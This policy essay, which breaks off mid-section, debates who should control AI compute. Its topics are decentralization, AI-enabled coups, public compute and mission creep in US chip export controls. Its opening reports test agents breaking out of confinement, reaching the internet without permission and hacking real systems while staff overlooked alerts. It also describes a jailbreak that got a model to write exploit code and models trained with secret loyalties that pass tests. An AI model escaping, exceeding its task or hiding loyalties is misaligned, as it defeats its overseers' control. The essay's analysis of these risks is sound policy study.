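In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had broken into real computer systems during tests. These incidents illustrate why someone might need to stop an AI system.

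OpenAI had warnings before July, when its agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), about two months before the breach an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

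On July 19, 22 days later, agents hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure in two incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). In one, they escaped the computer that was supposed to confine them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company also said the agents were running without the safeguards it uses for public models.

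Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. When Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. But the company found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers offensive behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

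OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so its case is harder to dismiss as a side effect of hacking exercises. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Insurance Journal that this was more concerning, just as a student who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats only in computer class.

Monitoring can help detect misbehavior by AI agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the catalog cannot include incidents that nobody noticed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the written reasoning of OpenAI's new model, Astra, revealed much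 less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's.

These incidents show that someone needs to be able to stop an AI system, but also that whoever has this ability may not use it in time. OpenAI controlled the machines, received an alert and investigated it, yet let the evaluation continue. A lab also has a commercial reason to keep its tests running, which supports giving an outsider some authority. But the incidents did not test a government's power to intervene, so they provide no evidence that officials would have judged the June alert better than OpenAI's staff did.

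They provide better evidence for compulsory reporting. OpenAI's agents had been active since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this from outside researchers. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has since said that standards for disclosing such incidents are overdue, and has promised a voluntary framework. Some safety researchers told Fortune they doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. A government could require disclosure without gaining any power to turn off a company's chips.

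The incidents also happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating models. A rule that covered only large training runs would not have stopped them, so to prevent similar cases an overseer would need authority over how labs run models as well. Decentralists can add that the agents belonged to two of the most centralized developers in the industry and that independent researchers exposed the wiki activity. But OpenAI could turn its agents off once it decided to, while the same decision might have no effect on a network built so that nobody can shut it down.

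### Where the two sides differ

Both sides believe that AI could confer enormous power and that people could abuse control over compute. They differ partly on whether defense can keep up with attack. Nielsen asks whether science will eventually find "recipes for ruin," meaning cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophe, and contrasts a vulnerable world with a "friendly" one in which such recipes are extremely unlikely. He sees a range of possibilities between the two, and doubts that ordinary testing can settle the question because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. People who expect protective technology to win can tolerate widespread access to powerful AI, while those who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive years before the defenses will want a way to delay those capabilities.

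The two sides also disagree about whether small owners could ever hold a meaningful share of compute. If they couldn't, decentralization would give up some control over dangerous systems without doing much to restrain the labs. But large labs, supervised or unsupervised, would not be the only option if small owners could hold that much. Measurements of how much compute decentralized networks can gather are directly relevant to this disagreement, but not to the one about defense.

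The deepest disagreement is over whether any institution can hold such power for decades without abusing it. Nielsen sees reason for cautious hope in the fact that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet large technology companies have done less harm with such information than he would have expected. He wants researchers to find out why, and to design surveillance that prevents catastrophe while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Decentralists could reply that companies and governments have had little opportunity so far to combine this information with capable AI. They would also judge an oversight system by the worst government that might inherit it, while supporters tend to ask whether courts, elections and careful design could restrain that government.

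## The case for spreading power through institutions

Democracies already divide power among courts, legislatures, companies and public bodies, and a third group of writers wants to divide power over AI in the same way. They share the decentralists' fear that a few people will control the strongest systems, but their remedies don't require a network that nobody can shut down. They propose law, competition, publicly funded alternatives and checks inside the labs, so that anyone with power over AI has to deal with others who can refuse to cooperate.

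### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, as Buterin does, that AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, even in an established democracy. Today, a coup needs soldiers who follow orders, and the new regime needs officials, police and workers who keep doing their jobs. The paper describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup.

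- **Singular loyalty.** A president or general replaces human staff and soldiers with AI systems and robots that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve them covertly. It passes its tests, enters military or government service and acts later. Since AI helps to build its successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a lab or government have AI far stronger than anyone else's, and use it for planning, cyberattacks or weapons design until they can take over.

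Compute matters most for exclusive access, because it determines how many copies of a model its owner can run. If one copy needs 50 chips, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could run about 34,000 copies at once, each handling several tasks. The lab's leaders would have a large expert workforce that nobody outside could match or question.

The main checks that Davidson and colleagues recommend fit these routes roughly as follows.

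| Route | What AI companies should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, officials included | Limit what government AI may do, and let no one person command enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and protect training from tampering | Buy military AI from several independent suppliers |
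| Exclusive access | Share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups, and disclose how the company uses its compute | Build the expertise to oversee labs, in the legislature as well as the executive |

Suppose each supplier of military AI has a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. A country that buys all its military AI from one company then has a 5% chance of losing control of all of it. If three companies each supply a third, the chance that all three have hidden loyalties falls to 1 in 8,000, though the chance that at least one does rises to 14%. The country accepts a larger risk of a partial mutiny, which its other forces could resist, in exchange for a much smaller risk of a total one. This works only if the suppliers are independent, because three companies that built on the same base model could all inherit the same flaw.

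Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader trying to seize power might remove these checks. They reply that no one could remove some of the checks alone, such as restrictions that a company builds into the models it sells to a government. They add that some leaders might attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. The first reply depends on the company resisting pressure from its own government, which may be its largest customer.

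These checks could also reduce the danger of AI systems taking power for themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that human plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take power itself.

### Alternatives below the frontier

Checks on the leading labs would be easier to enforce if people did not depend on those labs for everything. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, maps what else exists. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and examined nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. Three groups also wrote case studies of their own work: OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI. Vance-Law and Bligen reach four findings:

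1. AI development does not have to end in concentration.
2. An alternative can succeed without being as capable as a frontier model.
3. A few companies still dominate chipmaking and the largest training runs, but people have built working systems at every other stage.
4. Most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples that make the second and fourth findings plausible. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Neither project needs a frontier model or gives anyone a dangerous capability.

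A study of this kind can show that alternatives exist, but not that they are common or likely to last. People who build a system are also not neutral judges of it. The third finding is a major limitation, because chipmaking and frontier training are the stages where a few companies and governments have the most power. A cassava model that frees a farmer from dependence on a cloud company would not stop a general with robot troops or a lab with exclusive access to a much stronger system.

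### Public and pooled compute

Some advocates therefore want public or shared institutions to train large models themselves. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, where scientists could do frontier research without joining a private lab. He accepts that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers toward designs and safety methods the labs overlook. He cites the internet as a precedent, since it grew out of a research network and stayed open because people like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. The comparison is limited because every training run has to be paid for, while copying a protocol costs almost nothing.

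National programs already exist. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. India's BharatGen combines public funding, national compute, academic partners and a nonprofit structure. Canada's government is supporting an open-source AI initiative that Mozilla and the research institute Mila announced in September 2026. Such programs make a country less dependent on foreign companies, though a government that pays for a lab can also pressure it.

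The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, is organizing Project Tapestry, which would pool the resources of many countries. Under the plan in *Project Tapestry*, partners receive a shared base model, train it further on their own data and computers, and send back changes to the weights. A central team combines these changes into a better base model, and the cycle repeats. Partners never have to hand over sensitive data, and each may build its own version of the model and own it outright. The training is decentralized but not permissionless, because the partners are known institutions that a court could reach.

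The project explicitly addresses capture. The AI Alliance's *Workshop Report* quotes Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, one of the project's designers, telling a planning meeting that partners must not "have things yanked" from them because somebody changed strategy. A partner with its own copy of the weights can keep using them whatever the others decide. But someone still has to choose which changes enter the next base model, and partners who fell out with the central team could keep the old model without getting its successor. The designers want a public-style record of every contribution, the ability to undo any of them, and review rights like those in open-source software. These measures would make favoritism easier to spot. IBM staff hold leading roles in the project, and Nvidia and AMD employees attended the meeting, so established hardware companies also have a voice in it.

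Tapestry's first experiments, completed in September 2026, linked four sites in India, Australia and the United States. They worked, and training at one site continued when another dropped out. But three results bear on who would hold power in such a consortium:

- Halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. Partners with poor connections may therefore struggle to contribute.
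- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Unequal compute could become unequal influence.
- Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but not significantly how it behaved in open-ended use. A country could own its version of the model and still have one that acts like everyone else's.

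The AI Alliance plans to use another developer's existing open-weight model as its first shared base. It hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project secures enough compute, data and money.

The AI Alliance and the Decentralization Research Center disagree about whether that attempt matters. The AI Alliance holds that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance," because people will keep using foreign models if the local ones are much worse. This is convincing for general assistants and for cyberdefense, where a weaker model may lose to a stronger attacker, but much less so for crop diagnosis. How good an alternative has to be depends on the power it is supposed to limit. An adequate model protects customers if a supplier refuses to serve them, but offsetting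 a military or strategic advantage would require a comparable one.

### Competition and many overseers

Competition policy aims to keep several strong companies in the market instead of creating a public one. Governments can block mergers, require a cloud company to offer rival labs the same terms as its own lab, or forbid it to own a lab. Any of these would make it harder for a cloud company like Google to exploit a lab like Anthropic that rents its compute. More competitors at the frontier would also narrow the leader's advantage and so reduce the danger of exclusive access.

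Ordinary competition law may miss the problem, however. By Akimitsu's figures, cloud services and the use of frontier models both fall below US agencies' threshold for high concentration, yet a lab that loses its cloud provider could be crippled long before it found another. Chipmaking is far more concentrated, but a company may have won its position lawfully by making the best product. People who worry about race dynamics object that closer competition gives every lab more reason to cut corners on safety.

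The Cosmos Institute's essay *When Decentralization Fails*, in a passage Belshaw reproduces in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, concedes that no arrangement of smaller bodies can undo the concentration of frontier training. It argues instead for a dense layer of institutions where people use AI, so that labs "must satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator." For example, a hospital network, an insurer and a school system might each set conditions before buying, and a lab that wanted to escape them all would have to win over each one separately. These customers would have little say over a model that a lab used only internally, which is the case that worries Davidson and colleagues most.

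The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* puts more weight on political pressure, including worker organizing and a "zero-trust" policy agenda. OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave, which shows that workers can influence a lab's decisions. But that threat works only while the company needs them, so employees would lose their leverage if AI took over their work, just as soldiers would if AI replaced them.

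### Reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize two common attitudes. One is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they find among AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats today's professions and rules as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organizations can change.

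Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. They would ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it unsafe, whereas someone who wants to protect existing practice might accept the delay. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organization, STABL, to study such questions.

Unlike people who want to control compute, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses that does not rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defenses. Resilience also protects people without concentrating power in anyone's hands. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whoever launches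 it, and making it resilient gives nobody a means of control they could abuse.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right that society adopts AI slowly, the three routes to a coup differ in urgency. Replacing an army or a civil service with AI would take years of purchasing, training and legal change, and legislators could intervene at each stage. Exclusive access offers much less warning, because a lab could use its own model internally without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it.

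### Capture and delay

Decentralists reply that powerful people capture institutions. Rahman (2025) offers evidence for this in *Is Another AI Possible*, although he wants public-interest alternatives, not unstoppable networks. He argues that the largest technology companies use their scale, lobbying and growing government support to shape research, markets and policy in their own favor. He also argues that industry has displaced the universities that once led nonprofit AI work. The institutions meant to restrain these companies may therefore already depend on them.

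The public also cannot rely on a powerful company's promise to share. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto in August 2026 that warned against concentrating AI in the name of safety. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, Masnick (2026) agrees with the warning but calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to act on it.

Spreading power across many institutions partly protects against capture, since capturing one regulator is easier than capturing a regulator, a legislature, several courts and a dozen large customers. Voters can also replace a captured official, while a network that resists all control may be impossible to repair. But the protection is weakest against a president attempting a coup, which is the case that matters most. The president would attack the courts, the press and the regulators together, and the failure of one would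 make the failure of the others more likely.

Supporters of compute oversight have a different worry, that governments are moving too slowly. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) describes governments debating, drafting and waiting while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. By then, OpenAI had paused training twice since July. "There are no adults in this room," Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told the New York Times. The alternatives are not moving much faster. The Decentralization Research Center will publish its policy recommendations in 2027, and Tapestry has not yet trained its own base model.

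Kapoor and colleagues could answer that slow adoption gives institutions time to catch up. That is reasonable for jobs, medicine and most of government, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

Satisfying both groups of critics is hard. A regulator who could halt a training run within an hour would be worth capturing, and requiring several parties to approve the order would make abuse harder but the response slower. Many of the checks Davidson and colleagues propose avoid this trade-off because they take effect before an emergency. Neither an audit for secret loyalties nor a rule against buying all military AI from one supplier gives anyone the power to shut anything down, so neither would help once a dangerous system was running.

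## How the purposes of US chip controls have widened

The US government already uses concentrated compute as a source of power over other countries. Since October 2022, it has required exporters to get permission to sell the most capable AI chips to China, and it has changed the terms several times. If decentralists are right about how governments treat such powers, we would expect officials to have used this one for purposes largely unrelated to the original ones.

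### What would count as mission creep

Mission creep occurs when officials use an existing power for a purpose that was not among the specific reasons they gave for creating it, without new approval from the legislature. Any one of three findings would clear a later purpose of the charge:

- It was among the original reasons.
- It made no difference, because officials would have taken the same decisions for the original reasons alone.
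- Congress authorized it.

The test for mission creep has to use the specific reasons given for the controls. Officials have justified chip rules by "national security and foreign policy interests", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly anything one government might want from another. If that phrase were the only standard, almost no use of the controls would count as mission creep.

### Weapons and surveillance, 2022 and 2023

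The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licenses. The bureau explained the first chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and develop autonomous military systems. It also said China was using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights."

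The rule required licenses for advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant gave a strong reason for approval. The bureau did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape human control or that a lab might release an unsafe model.

The controls cut off ordinary Chinese internet companies as well as the military. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made it hard to tell which purchases would end up in weapons. The breadth of the controls makes it difficult to separate their military purpose from an attempt to slow China's whole AI industry.

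Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them just within the limits. In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by dropping the test of connection speed. It also required licenses for exports to dozens more countries, to keep buyers there from passing chips on to China. The revision made the controls stricter but added no obvious new purpose.

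### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still gave weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as reasons for the rule, but added economic strength. It said the United States should not let AI development move abroad and should make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

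Eighteen close allies could buy without limit, and buyers anywhere except in countries the administration considered hostile could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. Larger orders from ordinary buyers in each remaining country counted toward a shared cap of 50,000 chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 78 days, so a country under the cap could still have trained a large model. But OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 34 times as large. The caps would have done more to preserve an American lead than to keep other countries out of AI. The White House made a similar point when it described one provision as "keeping frontier training at home."

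A government could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The first two conditions could help stop chips from reaching China, but the clean energy condition had no connection to that goal. By including it, the administration was openly trading access to compute for cooperation on something else.

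The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry, partners and allies had protested. The bureau said at the time that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

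### The H20: a halt, a trade and a 15% share

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the tighter limits of 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China. Officials told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a reason that matched the 2022 rule. Three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.

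The chip had not changed in those three months, but the trade talks had progressed. China, which dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets used in cars, electronics and weapons, had restricted exports of them that spring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 decision was part of the trade deal on magnets. In exchange for the same concession, each government had eased restrictions on exports the other country needed.

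In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China. Trump said the government had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained it down. When Nvidia reported its results later that month, the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, so no one had been required to explain in an official text how the money served national security. The deal probably raised little because China discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

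### The H200 terms

On December 8, 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing had negotiated the arrangement and that Huang had lobbied for it for months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security measures a chip's processing power by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. Within nine months of stopping the H20 as a military risk, officials permitted the H200, which has more than six times its processing power. They had a respectable argument, since Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were faster still and remained off limits. Jeffrey Kessler,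 who runs the bureau, said in a statement that export controls should evolve with technology, and that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

The formal terms appeared in January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge each application on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions. Some of them address military risk:

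- The sale must not break the existing bans on military uses and users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States.

Other conditions protect American industry. A sale to China must not delay any order from a US customer or use factory capacity needed for one. Nvidia's total H200 shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. The bureau's explanation of the rule refers to America's "technological superiority" and does not mention human rights.

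It does not mention money either, but its terms allowed the government to collect some. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to China would not normally pass through the United States. But the easier review applied only to exports from the United States, and shipments from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The chips therefore had to enter the country first, and the government had just raised import tariffs on chips that met the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rate was 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, which may explain why the chips had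 to go through the United States.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments were "trivial", although the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese firms, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China was also restricting them. In August it began allowing limited deliveries, but required companies to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chipmakers. If so, the US has less bargaining power when it offers China access to its chips.

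Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. A 25% tariff on the full value of those sales would come to $600 million, less than 0.01% of annual federal spending.

### The position in late 2026

The bureau tightened the controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, and the rules on physical shipments did not clearly prevent this. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is about 760 H100s, counting linked sites together. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

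The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule's official purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over it days earlier.

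The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with an American parent are largely exempt. A Malaysian firm building a data center near Kuala Lumpur would need a license for its chips, while an American cloud company building next door might not. The exemption has a security rationale, since officials may find American companies easier to police, but it also gives an advantage abroad to the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

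### How the purposes changed

In the table, "stated" means officials gave the purpose publicly. "Evident" means the terms or circumstances suggest the purpose, although the official text does not state it. A dash means neither applies.

| Step | Military | Human rights | Industrial | Revenue | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Stated | Stated | Disputed | – | – |
| October 2023 revision | Stated | Carried over | Disputed | – | – |
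| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | – | Stated |
| H20 halt, April 2025 | Stated | – | – | – | – |
| Diffusion Rule withdrawal, May 2025 | – | – | Stated | – | – |
| H20 resumption, July 2025 | – | – | – | – | Stated |
| 15% deal, August 2025 | – | – | – | Stated | – |
| H200 terms, January 2026 | Stated | – | Stated | Evident | Evident |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Stated | – | Evident | – | – |

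Three purposes became more prominent, while human rights became less so. Human rights were among the main reasons for the controls in 2022 and January 2025, but officials did not cite them for the H200 terms or when announcing the remote-access rule. The US government now attaches conditions to chip sales about its own supply but none about surveillance, which suggests that it has changed its priorities as well as added to them.

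### Whether the industrial purpose is new

One objection to the charge of mission creep is that economic leadership was a purpose of the controls from the start. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* linked the 2022 rule to government subsidies meant to restore American leadership in chipmaking. Three weeks before the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Congress had also written in the 2018 act that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing.

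The 2022 rule itself is weaker evidence for this view. In it, the bureau noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but then turned immediately to military uses. Even so, officials did not stretch the law by pursuing an industrial purpose, because Congress had approved that purpose in the act four years before the first chip controls. Anyone who objects to using export law to protect an economic lead is therefore objecting to the law itself.

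### Bargaining and revenue

Using the controls for bargaining is harder to judge. Governments often accept a small risk to remove a larger one, so an official could have approved the H20 for purely military reasons, to secure the rare-earth magnets used in fighter aircraft and missiles. This weakens the objection that the H20 should have stayed blocked if it threatened American security and should never have been blocked if it did not. Congress also allows export controls that serve foreign policy. The clean energy condition in the Diffusion Rule is harder to defend on military or foreign policy grounds, though the rule never took full effect.

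Raising revenue fails all three parts of the test. Nobody gave it as a reason for the controls in 2022. It affected a decision, since Trump himself said the companies had to pay for approval. Congress had not authorized it, and had forbidden the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. Even if a share of sales is not an application fee, as the government could argue, raising money is still not a purpose of the act. The payment also cannot be a security measure, because giving the government 15% of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to an army.

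The H200 tariff is a less clear case of mission creep. Import duties have their own legal basis, and officials had a separate reason to bring the chips into the United States, which was to test them. The tariff would still be mission creep if the government limited the easier review to exports from the United States in order to tax them. The two measures use the same performance thresholds, which suggests that officials designed them together but does not prove why.

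### May an elected government change its mind?

Trump won an election after the Biden administration wrote the first rules. Voters choose a new president partly to get new policies, so it would be strange if the reasons given in 2022 bound every later administration. This is a good defense of the changes in strictness and the greater weight on industry. It is a weaker defense of the revenue deal, because winning an election does not entitle a president to use a power that Congress granted for one purpose to pursue another.

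Elections are also a slow check on a power that officials can redirect in weeks. The act lets the bureau change its rules without consulting the public first. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, and so did the remote-access rule, with 60 days for comments afterward. The people most affected cannot vote in American elections. A data center owner in Brazil can do little except ask its own government to complain, although complaints from allies did help end the Diffusion Rule.

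### Selling exemptions

Several of the disputed steps loosened the controls. Decentralists fear a government that tightens its control of compute to gain power, but a government that lets Nvidia sell more chips does the opposite, because more people then have compute. On this view, the revenue deal was undignified and perhaps unlawful, but it did not threaten anyone's freedom.

Officials can only sell exemptions from a ban that exists. Once exemptions bring in money or concessions, officials have a reason to keep restrictions that no longer protect anyone, and to write new ones broad enough that companies will pay to escape them. Buyers can also lose their supply. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules and still lost the right to sell it. A Chinese company that builds its business on licensed chips needs both the US and Chinese governments to keep allowing the sales.

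There is little evidence that officials have kept or created restrictions in order to take a share of Nvidia's sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule, the largest recent tightening, could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. A government that mainly wanted a share of that revenue would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

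### Whether this was capture

The chip controls are a form of compute oversight, but they have never been an AI safety tool, so they cannot be an example of a safety tool being captured. American labs need no export license to train a model in the United States, however dangerous it might be, and officials who review a sale to China do not ask whether the buyer tests its models properly. The Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety measure because it set security standards for storing the weights of advanced closed models, but its aim was to keep adversaries from stealing them.

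Officials may still have captured a national security tool, and the 15% deal fits the definition of capture. Congress gave them export control powers to prevent harm abroad, but they used those powers to raise money for the government. The deal is less corrupt because the money was for public funds rather than for any official personally, but raising money is still not the purpose of those powers.

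Capture by Nvidia is harder to establish. Huang lobbied for the H200 sales, Trump approved them, and Nvidia earned billions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up approvals. But an official who believed that Chinese developers should depend on American chips would also have wanted the sales to go through. The administration also later imposed a rule that could cost Nvidia far more than it had gained.

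Decentralists can fairly point out that a future safety regulator would rely on the same few suppliers, and that the first government to use those suppliers to control AI was selling exemptions within three years. Supporters of oversight can answer that export law gives officials unusual freedom, since its purposes are vague and officials have no duty to consult anyone in advance, and that Congress could write a tighter safety law. But tighter drafting has limits, because Congress had already told officials not to charge for export licenses and the administration still found a way to ask for money.

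## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the same export law to models from Anthropic, an American lab. The order stayed in force for 18 days and led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Advocates of decentralized AI fear this kind of power, but the case only partly supports their remedy, because the government did not need to control any chips to use it.

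### From the letter to the withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for the public, blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyberdefense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

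At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

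On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane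 points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

### How access became an export

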